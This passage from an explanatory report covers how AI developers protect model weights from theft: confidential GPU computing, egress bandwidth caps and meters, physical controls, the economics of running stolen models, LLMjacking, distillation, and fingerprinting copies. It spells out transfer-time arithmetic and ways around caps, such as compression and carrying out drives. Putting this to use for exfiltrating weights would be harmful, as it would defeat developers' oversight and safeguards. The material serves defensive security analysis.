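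The 10 to 20% that Jain and colleagues cite and the near-parity on Blackwell can both be accurate, because the result depends largely on the software and workload. NVIDIA's figure of up to 98% of normal performance is closer to the best case than the usual one, since only two of the 14 configurations in its own table reached 98%. An operator with unmodified software should expect a much larger loss until it has tested its own service. A service that used 100 GPUs needs about 103 for the same output with a 3% loss, and about 164 with a 39% loss.

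Loading may also become faster. A newer method encrypts data on the PCIe connection and lets the GPU read the virtual machine's memory without a bounce buffer. It requires support in the processor, the GPU and the operating system. According to Gu and colleagues, Linux gained the first parts of this support in February 2026, with more planned. In June, Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential AI services, described the wider support as still to come.

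### Protecting the largest models

NVIDIA's first release of confidential computing for the H100 allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine, and one GPU has far too little memory for a leading model. NVIDIA later added a mode that gives one virtual machine all eight Hopper GPUs in a server but leaves the traffic between them unencrypted. Because each GPU keeps its share of the weights, the traffic during serving is mostly intermediate results. Someone who tapped it would learn more about users' conversations than about the weights.

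That mode also cannot replace its encryption keys while the virtual machine is running. NVIDIA warns that a sophisticated attacker could record the encrypted traffic and try to break it, and says operators have to restart the virtual machine to get new keys. Restarting is awkward for a service that would otherwise run for weeks.

Blackwell encrypts traffic between GPUs. In August 2025, NVIDIA's software limited a B200 virtual machine to one GPU. By mid-2026, NVIDIA listed support for up to eight, and Asad and Grunseid had tested that configuration. Eight B200s provide about 1,464 GB of usable memory, which is enough for a trillion-parameter model at 1 byte per parameter but not for the 2,000 GB it needs at 2 bytes.

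Operators can spread a larger model over several servers, but confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, the usual method for sending data straight from a GPU to the network, so the data has to pass through each virtual machine instead. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows a service. NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, addresses the problem by making the protected system larger. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single protected domain with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, enough to hold a very large model.

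### Who uses it

The design guide Anthropic co-wrote and Google DeepMind's recommendation of encryption in use do not show that either company runs production models this way. NVIDIA's marketing to model developers does not show that they have adopted the technology. Amazon's Nitro design does not by itself mean that the GPUs attached to Nitro servers run in confidential mode.

Smaller companies have built their business on the technology. Tinfoil and Confidential.ai both promote confidential AI services and publish measurements of their performance.

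VentureBeat reports that in a survey by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production and another 57% were piloting it. The figures cover all uses, such as protecting medical or financial records, so they do not show how many AI models run this way. Jain and colleagues believe that most AI services still operate without it.

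## Why the size of a model makes it hard to remove unnoticed

To run a stolen model elsewhere, an attacker who has copied its weights from GPU memory still has to get the copy out of the operator's network, either through a network connection or on a storage device that someone carries away. The weights of a leading model can take up a terabyte or more, which gives defenders a chance to notice the transfer or slow it down. A stolen password or a folder of documents, by contrast, hardly shows up in a data centre's traffic.

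Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. A limit on outgoing data, called an egress limit, can therefore work even if the attacker already controls the serving host and the defenders don't know how the break-in happened.

### How long the transfer takes

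The shortest possible transfer time is the size of the weights divided by the rate at which data may leave:

minimum time = size ÷ permitted rate

A model with 1.05 trillion parameters at 1 byte each takes up 1,050 GB. Network speeds are usually in bits per second, and a byte is 8 bits, so the weights come to 8.4 trillion bits. Over a connection limited to 100 megabits (100 million bits) per second, the transfer takes:

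8.4 trillion ÷ 100 million = 84,000 seconds, or about 23 hours

Under a cap of 10 GB a day, it takes:

1,050 ÷ 10 = 105 days

The second limit is much tighter because 10 GB spread over a day averages less than 1 megabit per second. The same calculation gives these times for other limits, and for a copy stored at half the precision:

| Limit on outgoing data | 1,050 GB (1 byte per parameter) | 525 GB (half a byte) |
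|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.3 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 23 hours | 12 hours |
| 10 GB per day | 105 days | 53 days |
| 52.5 GB per year | 20 years | 10 years |

These are minimum times, because they assume the thief gets the whole allowance. If customers' answers use 8 GB of a 10 GB daily cap, only 2 GB is left, and the 1,050 GB would take 525 days.

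According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), a fast theft is over before anyone can intervene, but one that lasts days or weeks gives the security team time to detect and stop it. The paper adds that if the theft takes months or years, the model may have lost its value before the copy is complete. At 100 megabits per second, the team has less than a day to respond, so someone must be on duty at night to answer an alarm. RAND asks for a qualified team on call at all hours from SL2 upwards.

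### How operators build an egress limit

The operator first reduces the number of connections through which data can leave. At SL4, RAND calls for keeping the weights in a protected area, which can be a single server or an entire data centre, with a few defined connections to the outside. The limit on outgoing data has to cover the total across all connections, since ten connections with separate limits of 10 GB a day would let out 100 GB a day.

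The cap also has to be outside the control of the serving host's administrators, since anyone with their rights could switch off a cap that the host's own software enforces. Operators can prevent this by enforcing the cap in network equipment that a different team manages.

RAND's SL3 benchmark limits only some of the ways to reach the weights. One option lets researchers run their own code on a server that holds the weights if total output stays below, for example, 1% of the weights' size per year. RAND also suggests a monthly quota of 1 GB for each approved researcher, with a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need more than 87 years to copy the 1,050 GB model. All 50 together would need 21 months, so the limit on accounts matters as much as the quota.

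At SL4, the limit covers every outgoing connection, and hardware enforces it, for instance with cables that cannot carry data faster than the limit allows. RAND gives 5% of the weights' size per year as an example of a suitable total, but says more research is needed to set the threshold accurately. All traffic also passes through simple, specialised hardware that accepts requests to use the model and cannot run arbitrary programs. An attacker who takes over the server therefore cannot easily reprogram the equipment that limits its outgoing data.

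*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 essay by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes adding several independent meters. The operator splits the light signal in the outgoing fibre-optic cable and sends it to separate devices that each count the data. The devices can be very simple, with a screen for staff to read and no internet connection, and some can come from a different manufacturing process in case one supplier's hardware has a back door. If the counts disagree, a meter has failed or someone has tampered with it.

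Alarms help the operator react before a thief has used up much of the allowance. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for automatic detection of sudden increases in traffic, unusually long connections and large increases in the number of connections. The detection system tracks activity over time for each user and for all users together. Measurements at the exit remain useful when an attacker has falsified the host's logs. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also recommends limits on transfers between internal systems, which could expose a theft before the data reaches an exit.

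Developers sometimes have good reasons to move a whole model, for example when they open a new data centre. Under RAND's requirements, several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each transfer and agree the number of copies in advance. The system must also record the transfer.

A stricter approach keeps these large transfers off the network. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, places every system that works directly with the weights in a "weight enclave". Each enclave occupies a single site, within a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. A physical bandwidth limit at the enclave's boundary is meant to prevent weight theft even if other measures fail. Any transfer too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted storage devices.

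This rule would make it hard to train one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be infeasible. They speculate that, for example, sites could exchange updates once a day for some kinds of training, using devices that staff carry between them. They leave open how low the bandwidth limit should be.

### What Anthropic has deployed

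Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, from May 2025, describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security controls. These restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold the weights. If unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, security systems can block the traffic. Many of the other controls follow established practice, but Anthropic considered bandwidth controls more specific to protecting weights. Its longer report called them experimental.

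Anthropic expected to lower the limits until an attacker would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of the rest of its systems. It had not reached that point in May 2025. Anthropic did not publish the permitted rate or say whether hardware enforces it, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its internal systems and why, which it says had the more immediate benefit of improving its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It also regards the limits as preparation for possibly moving weights to networks with no outside connection. It has not published a test of how well the limits work against a skilled attacker.

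The SL5 draft thanks senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions, but states that being thanked does not imply endorsement. The acknowledgment is therefore not evidence that either company has adopted the draft's bandwidth limits.

### Leaving room for customers

A very tight cap on outbound data is difficult for a public AI service because it has to send answers to its customers. According to Rinberg and colleagues (2025), AI services often need to move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres. If an operator had to allow 300 GB out a day, a thief could copy out the 1,050 GB model in three and a half days.

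RAND's example limit of 5% a year comes to 52.5 GB for this model, or about 144 MB a day. At 4 bytes per token, that is enough for 36 million tokens a day. A machine that generates 10,000 tokens a second would use up the day's allowance in an hour. Such a limit could suit a research system with few users, but hardly a popular public service.

This helps explain why egress limits caused what RAND calls a "heated debate" among its experts. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they would not significantly restrict legitimate use. Others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

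In Redwood Research's essay, Greenblatt is cautiously optimistic about using egress limits to protect a developer's most powerful model. He argues that if a developer expected such a model to process far more text in use than in training, it would usually do better to spend more on training. The model's lifetime output should therefore be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights, and might be smaller. That range is wide, and he calls the ratio of output to weights the main uncertainty in his proposal. He gave about a 25% chance that egress limits could cheaply force attackers to defeat the data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful extra defence. These are his rough estimates, and he notes that he is not a security expert.

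Operators can make a tighter cap on outbound data workable by sending out less. Customers already have their own prompts, so the service does not need to return them. Rejected drafts and intermediate reasoning can also stay inside the protected area, and researchers who use a model heavily can work on servers there.

The operator can also compress the answers. Greenblatt proposes placing a weaker model, whose theft would matter less, both inside and outside the protected network. Both sides can use this model to predict much of an answer, so the protected network only has to send corrections to the model's predictions.

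Rinberg and colleagues tested this kind of compression in 2026 on real conversations with AI systems. A standard small model reduced the text to 18% of its uncompressed size. When software chose a version adapted to the topic, the figure fell to 10%. An operator whose answers took up 10 GB a day could then, in principle, lower the cap to 1 GB a day, which would raise the minimum time to copy out the 1,050 GB model from 105 days to almost three years. However, both copies of the small model must produce exactly the same predictions. Tiny numerical differences between machines can make an answer unreadable, and the researchers have not fully solved this problem.

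Their more radical method sends only ten yes-or-no answers out of the protected network. A small model outside attempts a problem and asks ten questions about its own solution, and the powerful model inside answers them. On easier tests, this corrected 23% to 72% of the answers that the small model got wrong and a stronger one got right. But much of the gain came from the extra thinking rather than the powerful model's help. On one set of school mathematics problems, the small model corrected 23.3% of its mistakes with help and 19.1% when it answered its own questions. On a set of algebra problems, it did slightly better alone. Compressing full answers therefore looks more useful for now.

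### Smaller models and less precise copies

Egress limits protect small models much less. An attacker could send the 16 GB of weights in Llama 3 8B over a 100-megabit connection in about 21 minutes, or in less than two days under a cap of 10 GB a day. Developers also tend to use smaller models for large volumes of routine work, so the legitimate output is larger relative to the weights.

A thief might also compress a large model to shorten the transfer, accepting a less precise copy. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* examines this approach but still counts strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences.

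RAND therefore advises defenders setting a cap to assume half a byte per parameter, even if their own copy is more precise, and to allow for the possibility that part of a mixture-of-experts model could be dangerous on its own. It recommends treating the effective size as no more than a tenth of the actual size, and preferably less. For the 1,050 GB model, a tenth is 105 GB. A cap of 52.5 GB a year would then delay a theft by two years instead of 20, and a cap of 10 GB a day would delay it by less than 11 days.

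### Theft without the network

An egress limit does not stop an attacker who controls the serving host from running their own prompts on the model, because the answers need very little bandwidth. Greenblatt considers this serious but probably much less harmful than losing the weights. The operator can end this misuse by regaining control of the machine, but cannot take back a stolen copy.

Network limits also don't prevent theft on storage devices. One ordinary drive can hold 1,050 GB, and a person can carry it out of a building in minutes. Operators therefore need to control who can reach the machines and what leaves the site.

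At SL3, RAND requires at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between any public area and the servers. Staff search the premises for intruders frequently, for instance every hour, and for unauthorised devices about once a month. SL4 bans phones, laptops and USB sticks near the protected machines, and operators remove or seal unused USB ports. Entry requires enough approvals that nobody can reach the machines alone or with a single accomplice. At SL5, someone supervises every visit.

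Greenblatt's design goes further by keeping all equipment inside the building, though people can leave. The data centre has a single entrance, and guards search and scan everyone on the way out. Staff work in groups of, for example, five so that they can watch each other. This is easier in a data centre that rarely needs maintenance. Broken drives would also have to stay on site, since they may still hold readable data.

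The SL5 draft adds to the work of physical security, because under its rule for large transfers, staff carry the weights between buildings on devices. Operators should send the decryption key separately and release it only after staff at the destination have confirmed that the right device has arrived.

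## What it takes to run a stolen model, and what it would be worth

Stolen weights are a very large file that must be loaded onto suitable hardware before anyone can use the model. Running a model costs far less than training one, but it still takes equipment, software and skilled people. The stolen model's value depends on who the thief is and how quickly better models appear.

### The hardware

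The weights have to fit in GPU memory. NVIDIA's H200, a data-centre GPU, has 141 GB. The smallest number of GPUs that can hold a model is:

number of GPUs = size of the weights ÷ memory per GPU, rounded up

A model with 1.05 trillion parameters at 1 byte each takes up 1,050 GB, and 1,050 ÷ 141 is about 7.4, so the thief needs at least eight GPUs. Other levels of precision give these results:

| Bytes per parameter | Size of the weights | GPUs needed (141 GB each) | Memory left over |
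|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,100 GB | 15 | 15 GB |
| 1 | 1,050 GB | 8 | 78 GB |
| 0.5 | 525 GB | 4 | 39 GB |

The KV cache, activations and serving software must share the remaining memory. If each conversation needed as much cache as in Llama 3 70B, 78 GB would hold fewer than 60 conversations of 4,096 tokens, or only one of 131,072 tokens. Eight GPUs could therefore serve a small team, but a public service would need many more.

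At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU per hour, eight GPUs cost $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year. That is within the $1 million that RAND assumes a criminal group can spend on one operation, and it is trivial for a state. Some thieves avoid even this cost. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), in April an attacker used an exposed access token to start high-performance GPU machines at a victim's expense.

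### Software, settings and people

The thief also needs software that performs this particular model's calculations. A thief who controlled the serving host may have copied it along with the weights, and researchers have recovered such code from the memory of systems running smaller models. The software may still not work elsewhere, because it may rely on number formats that other GPUs lack or on internal services that only the developer runs.

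The tokenizer is a small file, but the model is useless without it, because the model receives each token as a number. With the wrong tokenizer, the number that stood for "cat" during training might now stand for "seven", and the answers would be nonsense.

Errors in the settings are harder to spot. A chat model is trained on text in a fixed layout, with markers that separate the user's message from the answer. If the thief gets this layout wrong, the model may still write fluently but make more mistakes.

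Commercial AI services also connect the model to programs that let it search the web, run code or read documents. A thief can use open-source substitutes, but a model that learned to use its developer's own tools may perform worse with them.

Keeping all this running takes engineers who have worked with large models. An AI company already employs them, and a state can recruit them. A criminal group would have to find someone with these rare skills and trust that person to keep quiet.

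Finally, a stolen model stays as it was on the day of the theft, while the developer keeps fixing faults and releasing better versions. A thief who still has access could steal the next version too, but each new transfer gives the defenders another chance to detect the theft.

### What a rival, a criminal group and a state would gain

A commercial rival could sell access to the stolen model at a low price, since it would have no training costs to recover. This is also the riskiest use, because the developer could become a customer, query the model, and look for signs that it is a copy, using methods described in the next section. A company that sells openly also has employees who might talk and assets that a court could seize. The rival would run less risk by using the model only internally, for example to produce training data for its own model.

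Criminals can make money from a stolen model without running it. SiliconANGLE reports that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, worked on several extortion cases in the second quarter of 2026 in which attackers had taken companies' own AI models, source code and prompts. The victims were technology, healthcare and media companies in North America and Europe. One group stole drug research and a model from a healthcare company and threatened to publish both unless the company paid. An extortionist doesn't need the GPUs, tokenizer or engineers required to run a model, but the victim has to believe the threat.

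Selling the file itself is less promising, because the first buyer can resell or publish it, and the price then collapses. A criminal group could instead keep the file secret and sell access to the model, but it would need to advertise on underground forums that investigators also read.

A state could keep a stolen model to itself. Its analysts and hackers could use it on government machines, where no outsider would see the answers, so the developer would have none to test. They would also avoid the monitoring that comes with a commercial account. Google suspects that UNC6508, an alleged China-linked group that has targeted academic, medical and military research institutions, has already run open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights) inside cloud systems it had broken into. This would have hidden its prompts from the companies that monitor commercial AI services. A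 stolen leading model would offer the same privacy and be more capable.

### How long the advantage would last

The value of a stolen model depends on what the thief could have used instead, and the alternatives improve quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and half of them held it for about seven weeks or less. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so some of the real leads were longer.

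Leading developers also have more rivals now. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model scoring 51 or more on its index before June 2026. Six weeks later, six developers did. A thief who can pay for a commercial service therefore gains little capability by stealing one developer's model, because a competitor will soon sell one that is as good.

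For someone who wants to run a model privately, the better comparison is with open-weight models. In Epoch AI's analysis of January to May 2026, the best of these were on average four months behind the best closed models. That figure counts an open model as having caught up once its score is statistically hard to tell apart from the closed model's. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the gap is six months.

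Both figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half, so a measured gap of four months would really be nearly eight. Epoch AI also notes that closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models. Someone who stole an unreleased model would have a longer lead over open models.

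Estimates for hacking ability are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. The model performed about as well as a closed model from February on short tasks, and as one from the previous November on longer simulated attacks.

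| Comparison | Average or estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed models, hacking ability | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 behind closed models, hacking ability | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Chinese behind US models since 2023, general ability | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

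The last row, from Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries, gives a rough idea of what the Chinese state might gain by stealing a model instead of using a domestic one.

A stolen model can stay ahead of free ones for longer than the average lag suggests. Epoch AI measures an open model's lag from the last day on which no closed model was clearly better, and the closed model it matches may already have been out for months by that day. OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150.0, on 7 August 2025. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored slightly higher, at 151.4, when it came out on 20 April 2026. Someone who stole GPT-5 on its release day would have been ahead of Kimi's developers for up to 256 days, although the margins of error are wide enough that the lead could have been shorter.

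Copying the weights uses up part of this period. Under the cap of 10 GB a day described earlier, copying the 1,050 GB model would leave at most about 150 of those 256 days. If customers' answers took up four-fifths of the cap, a free model would overtake the stolen one long before the copy was complete.

Epoch AI's figures are therefore evidence that a stolen model would not give a lasting advantage. They are consistent with an advantage of several months, which is short for a company planning its products but could be long enough for a hacking campaign.

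### Why a stolen model might still be worth having

The most obvious gain is the cost of training. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, and marks the figure as speculative. If one GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a plausible rate for an H200, the training would take:

6.6 × 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 46 million GPU-hours

At $3 an hour, that comes to nearly $140 million, more than 600 times the yearly cost of the eight GPUs in the earlier example. Staff, data and failed experiments would add to the total. Epoch AI's equally speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, or about $1 billion at the same price.

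This saving also shrinks with time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate continued, matching GPT-5 would cost about $70 million after eight months and $35 million after 16. Theft saves this money only for thieves who would otherwise have trained such a model, which includes some companies and states but hardly any criminals.

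Control over the model's behaviour may matter more to criminals and intelligence services. A developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, checks conversations for misuse and closes offending accounts. Someone who holds the weights immediately avoids the checks and can retrain the model to stop refusing. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) likewise notes that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

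Criminals can already get a capable model without safeguards for free. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. The extra danger from a theft therefore comes from whatever the leading closed models can do that open ones cannot.

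That difference can be large even when the lag is only a few months. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. A theft just after such a jump would be worth much more than one during a period of slow progress. A stolen model also keeps its abilities after a better one appears. If it can find flaws in a hospital's software, it can still find them a year later unless someone has fixed them.

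Weights are also useful for research. A thief can train the model further for a special purpose, use it to teach a smaller one, or study how it works inside. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods a developer used to create or improve them. A rival laboratory could apply those methods to its next model, so they could remain valuable after the stolen model is out of date. It is unclear how much anyone could learn this way from a leading closed model.

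### The LLaMA and Miqu leaks

Neither of the two best-known leaks of language model weights involved an attack on a running machine. In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the files where anyone could download them. In January 2024, an anonymous user published a model called Miqu. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed it was an older Mistral model and blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

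In both cases the developer had already given the files to outsiders, so nobody needed to read GPU memory. Hobbyists and researchers soon ran and adapted the leaked models, which were small enough for modest equipment. Neither case shows what would happen if a trillion-parameter model leaked, since few individuals could run one.

### Stolen access to AI services

Most thieves who want to use a leading model can do so far more easily by stealing a customer's login or API key (a code that lets a program send requests to the model through the customer's account) than by stealing the weights. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. The customer pays for the usage, and the thief needs no GPUs or engineers and automatically gets the developer's latest version.

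Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant described the trade in stolen AI access in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day, and some bills reached $1 million before the attackers lost access. One thief made over 500,000 requests in less than eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million, or about $2 per request.

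The thief in that case supplied stolen keys to Jet Night, a service that offered unlimited use of what it claimed were the most advanced models for about $60 a month. Comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250. Google says some groups break into companies, while others pool the stolen keys and resell access. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article, mentions discounts of up to 97% and sellers who promise a free replacement if the provider blocks an account.

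A criminal group with stolen weights would have to compete with these prices. At $60 a month, it would need about 290 subscribers to cover the rent on eight GPUs, before paying anyone or replacing an aging model. A reseller of stolen keys has almost none of these costs, but it loses access when victims notice the bills and cancel the keys. Google thinks this caused several outages that Jet Night announced. Stolen weights would give a more dependable service because the developer cannot switch them off.

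Demand for access is growing. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* reports that Google found average underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled during 2026. It adds that spies and data thieves also look for companies' own models, training data and prompts. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* quotes Google analyst Jamie Collier as saying that he had seen only a few cases at the start of the year but now saw a whole criminal ecosystem.

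Some users get access without stealing keys. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes groups that register accounts automatically and move from one free trial to the next. The developer can still monitor queries made through these methods, so they suit someone who wants cheap access better than someone who needs to hide what they are asking.

### Copying a model through its answers

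A rival can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a company sends the model many prompts and uses the answers to train a "student" model. TechInformed reports that Google found one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its reasoning, which is especially useful training material. The student is not an exact copy, and its owner still has to pay for training. But Mitchell (2026) explains in *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* that the imitator needs only an ordinary account.

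Egress limits cannot prevent this, because the service has to send answers to its customers. A collection of 100,000 answers, each with 1,000 tokens of 4 bytes, would take up 0.4 GB, less than a two-thousandth of the size of the 1,050 GB model. Developers instead have to look for suspicious patterns in customers' queries.

The attempts that Google blocked in 2025 came from private companies and researchers around the world, not from state hacking groups, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. This fits the incentives, since a company that sells its own model wants abilities it can build into a product and has reason to avoid an obvious break-in. A state may want the exact model and have the means to steal it.

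### Stealing research know-how

The most lasting gain from a theft may be knowledge of how to build the next model, because a better training method is useful for every later model and not only the stolen one. In a July 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that stealing what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, could save an adversary years of work.

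Know-how is also much easier to carry than a terabyte of weights. Some insights fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, and someone can pick one up by glancing at a screen. Experts consulted by RAND rated human intelligence operations, such as recruiting or deceiving staff, as highly feasible for every class of attacker. RAND's report relies on expert judgement and does not count actual thefts, so it cannot show how often such thefts happen.

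A thief who steals only know-how still needs the computing power and staff to train a model, which rules out most criminals. For a well-funded laboratory or state that already has both, know-how could be a better target than the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people or computers hold a complete insight. At the highest levels of protection, this could mean isolated buildings and limits on researchers' travel and communication, which would disrupt daily work more than securing the weights.

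## Recognising a stolen model, and what the law offers

A developer that suspects someone of using a stolen copy of its model first has to establish where the suspect's model came from. If the suspect has published the weights, or a court orders the suspect to hand them over, the developer can compare them with its own. If the suspect only sells access, the developer can send the model prompts and study the answers. For both situations, researchers have developed model fingerprints, which are measurable properties that reveal a model's origin.

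Much of this research responds to developers who copy an open model's weights, make superficial changes and claim to have trained the model from scratch, a practice that *FNF* (2026) describes. This is a milder offence than breaking into a server. The published results come mainly from open models, both because this offence involves them and because researchers can often look up how they are related, which makes them convenient for testing.

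### Comparing the weights

Training starts from random weights, so two developers who train separately end with different weights, even if they use the same architecture and similar data. Someone who copies a finished model and trains it further usually changes each weight only slightly, so the copy stays close to the original.

Cosine similarity is a simple measure of this closeness. It treats each model's weights as one long list of numbers:

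cosine similarity = sum of the products of matching numbers ÷ (length of list 1 × length of list 2)

The length of a list here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the lists are proportional, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites. Suppose the original model has just three weights, (1, 2, 2). One suspect has the weights (1, 2, 3) and another has (2, −2, 1):

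(1×1 + 2×2 + 2×3) ÷ (3 × 3.74) = 11 ÷ 11.22 ≈ 0.98

(1×2 + 2×(−2) + 2×1) ÷ (3 × 3) = 0 ÷ 9 = 0

With three numbers, a score of 0.98 could be a coincidence. With two independent lists of a million random numbers centred on zero, the score is typically within about 0.001 of zero, so even 0.1 would be strong evidence of a connection. Real weights are not entirely random, though. Some small parts of every language model hold mostly positive numbers, so those parts look similar even when the models are unrelated. An examiner has to leave those parts out or compare the score with scores for models known to be unrelated.

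*EverTracer* (2025) lists cosine similarity among several fingerprints that normally require full access to the weights or to the model's raw output scores. Cosine similarity works best when the two models have the same shape, while other methods tolerate more changes. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) builds a fingerprint without running the model. It combines the singular values of one type of matrix from each layer, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. In tests on several model families, the fingerprints clearly separated related models from unrelated ones. The similarity also remained stable after instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests), quantization and pruning (removing some of the weights).

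*FNF* instead compares the models' activity, running text through both to see which internal units respond together in each. This pattern does not depend on the order in which a model stores its weights, and related models can share it even if they differ in size.

### Testing whether two models were trained independently

Statistical tests of independent training estimate how often two unrelated models would, by chance, look as similar as the two being compared, which a similarity score alone does not show.

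The units inside a layer have no natural order. If two models had separate random starts, unit 7 in one has no special connection with unit 7 in the other. An examiner can therefore renumber the units of one model at random, measure the similarity again and repeat this many times. For independent models, the real numbering should score no better than the random ones. The examiner then calculates a p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the models are independent:

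p = (1 + number of random versions at least as similar) ÷ (1 + number of random versions)

If none of 999 random versions is as similar as the real one, p is 1 ÷ 1,000, or 0.001.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), a study from Stanford University, applied tests of this kind to all 210 possible pairs of 21 open models. The tests correctly identified every related pair, including those with fine-tuned models. The p-values are exact only under certain assumptions about the architecture and training. The researchers also built a more flexible test, which does not guarantee exact p-values but can find shared parts in models of different sizes. For example, it identified the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used as the starting point for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

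A tiny p-value shows that two models share an origin, but it does not prove theft, because both may have started from the same public model, like the customised models that Zen matched to their bases. The test also does not show which model came first. A developer can show the order with dated copies saved during training, which a thief who took only the finished weights would not have.

### Recognising a model by its answers

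A developer that cannot inspect a suspect model's weights can give the same prompts to that model and its own and compare the replies. In *PhyloLM* (2025), Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri used similarities in output to draw family trees for 111 open and 45 closed models, and the trees reflected known relationships. *TokenPrint* (2026) cites other recent work that fingerprints models by how they refuse requests or by traces of the random numbers that started their training.

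Rare knowledge and mistakes shared by two models can be especially strong evidence that one was copied from the other. In 2024, users accused a student team of making its model, Llama 3-V, by copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open Chinese model that reads images. Both models could read characters from ancient bamboo strips that the Chinese team had scanned and labelled itself, and both made some of the same errors. Two of the students apologised and withdrew their model.

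Ordinary prompts rarely produce such clear evidence. The suspect may add hidden instructions, filter the answers or run a copy at lower numerical precision, each of which changes the output. Two unrelated models can also sound alike because they learned from the same web pages. A model trained on another's answers, a practice called distillation, may imitate its style and mistakes without containing any of its weights, so similar answers alone cannot distinguish theft from distillation.

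Some methods search for prompts that make a particular model and its descendants respond in a recognisable way. According to *EverTracer*, these prompts often look unnatural, and small changes to the input can stop them from working.

### Deliberately placed marks

Developers can also add a watermark, a hidden pattern that they can later recognise. One kind marks the text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a serving program that uses a secret rule to divide the vocabulary before each token and slightly favours one part. If the favoured part is half the vocabulary, unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 favoured ones, with a standard deviation of:

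√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1

A count of 140 favoured tokens is 5.7 standard deviations above that average. If the tokens behave independently, the chance of unmarked text reaching that count is less than one in 100 million.

The serving program adds this mark, so it identifies text from the developer's own service, not text from a copy of the weights running elsewhere. The mark is more useful against distillation, because a developer may be able to find traces of it in a model that a rival trained on the service's answers.

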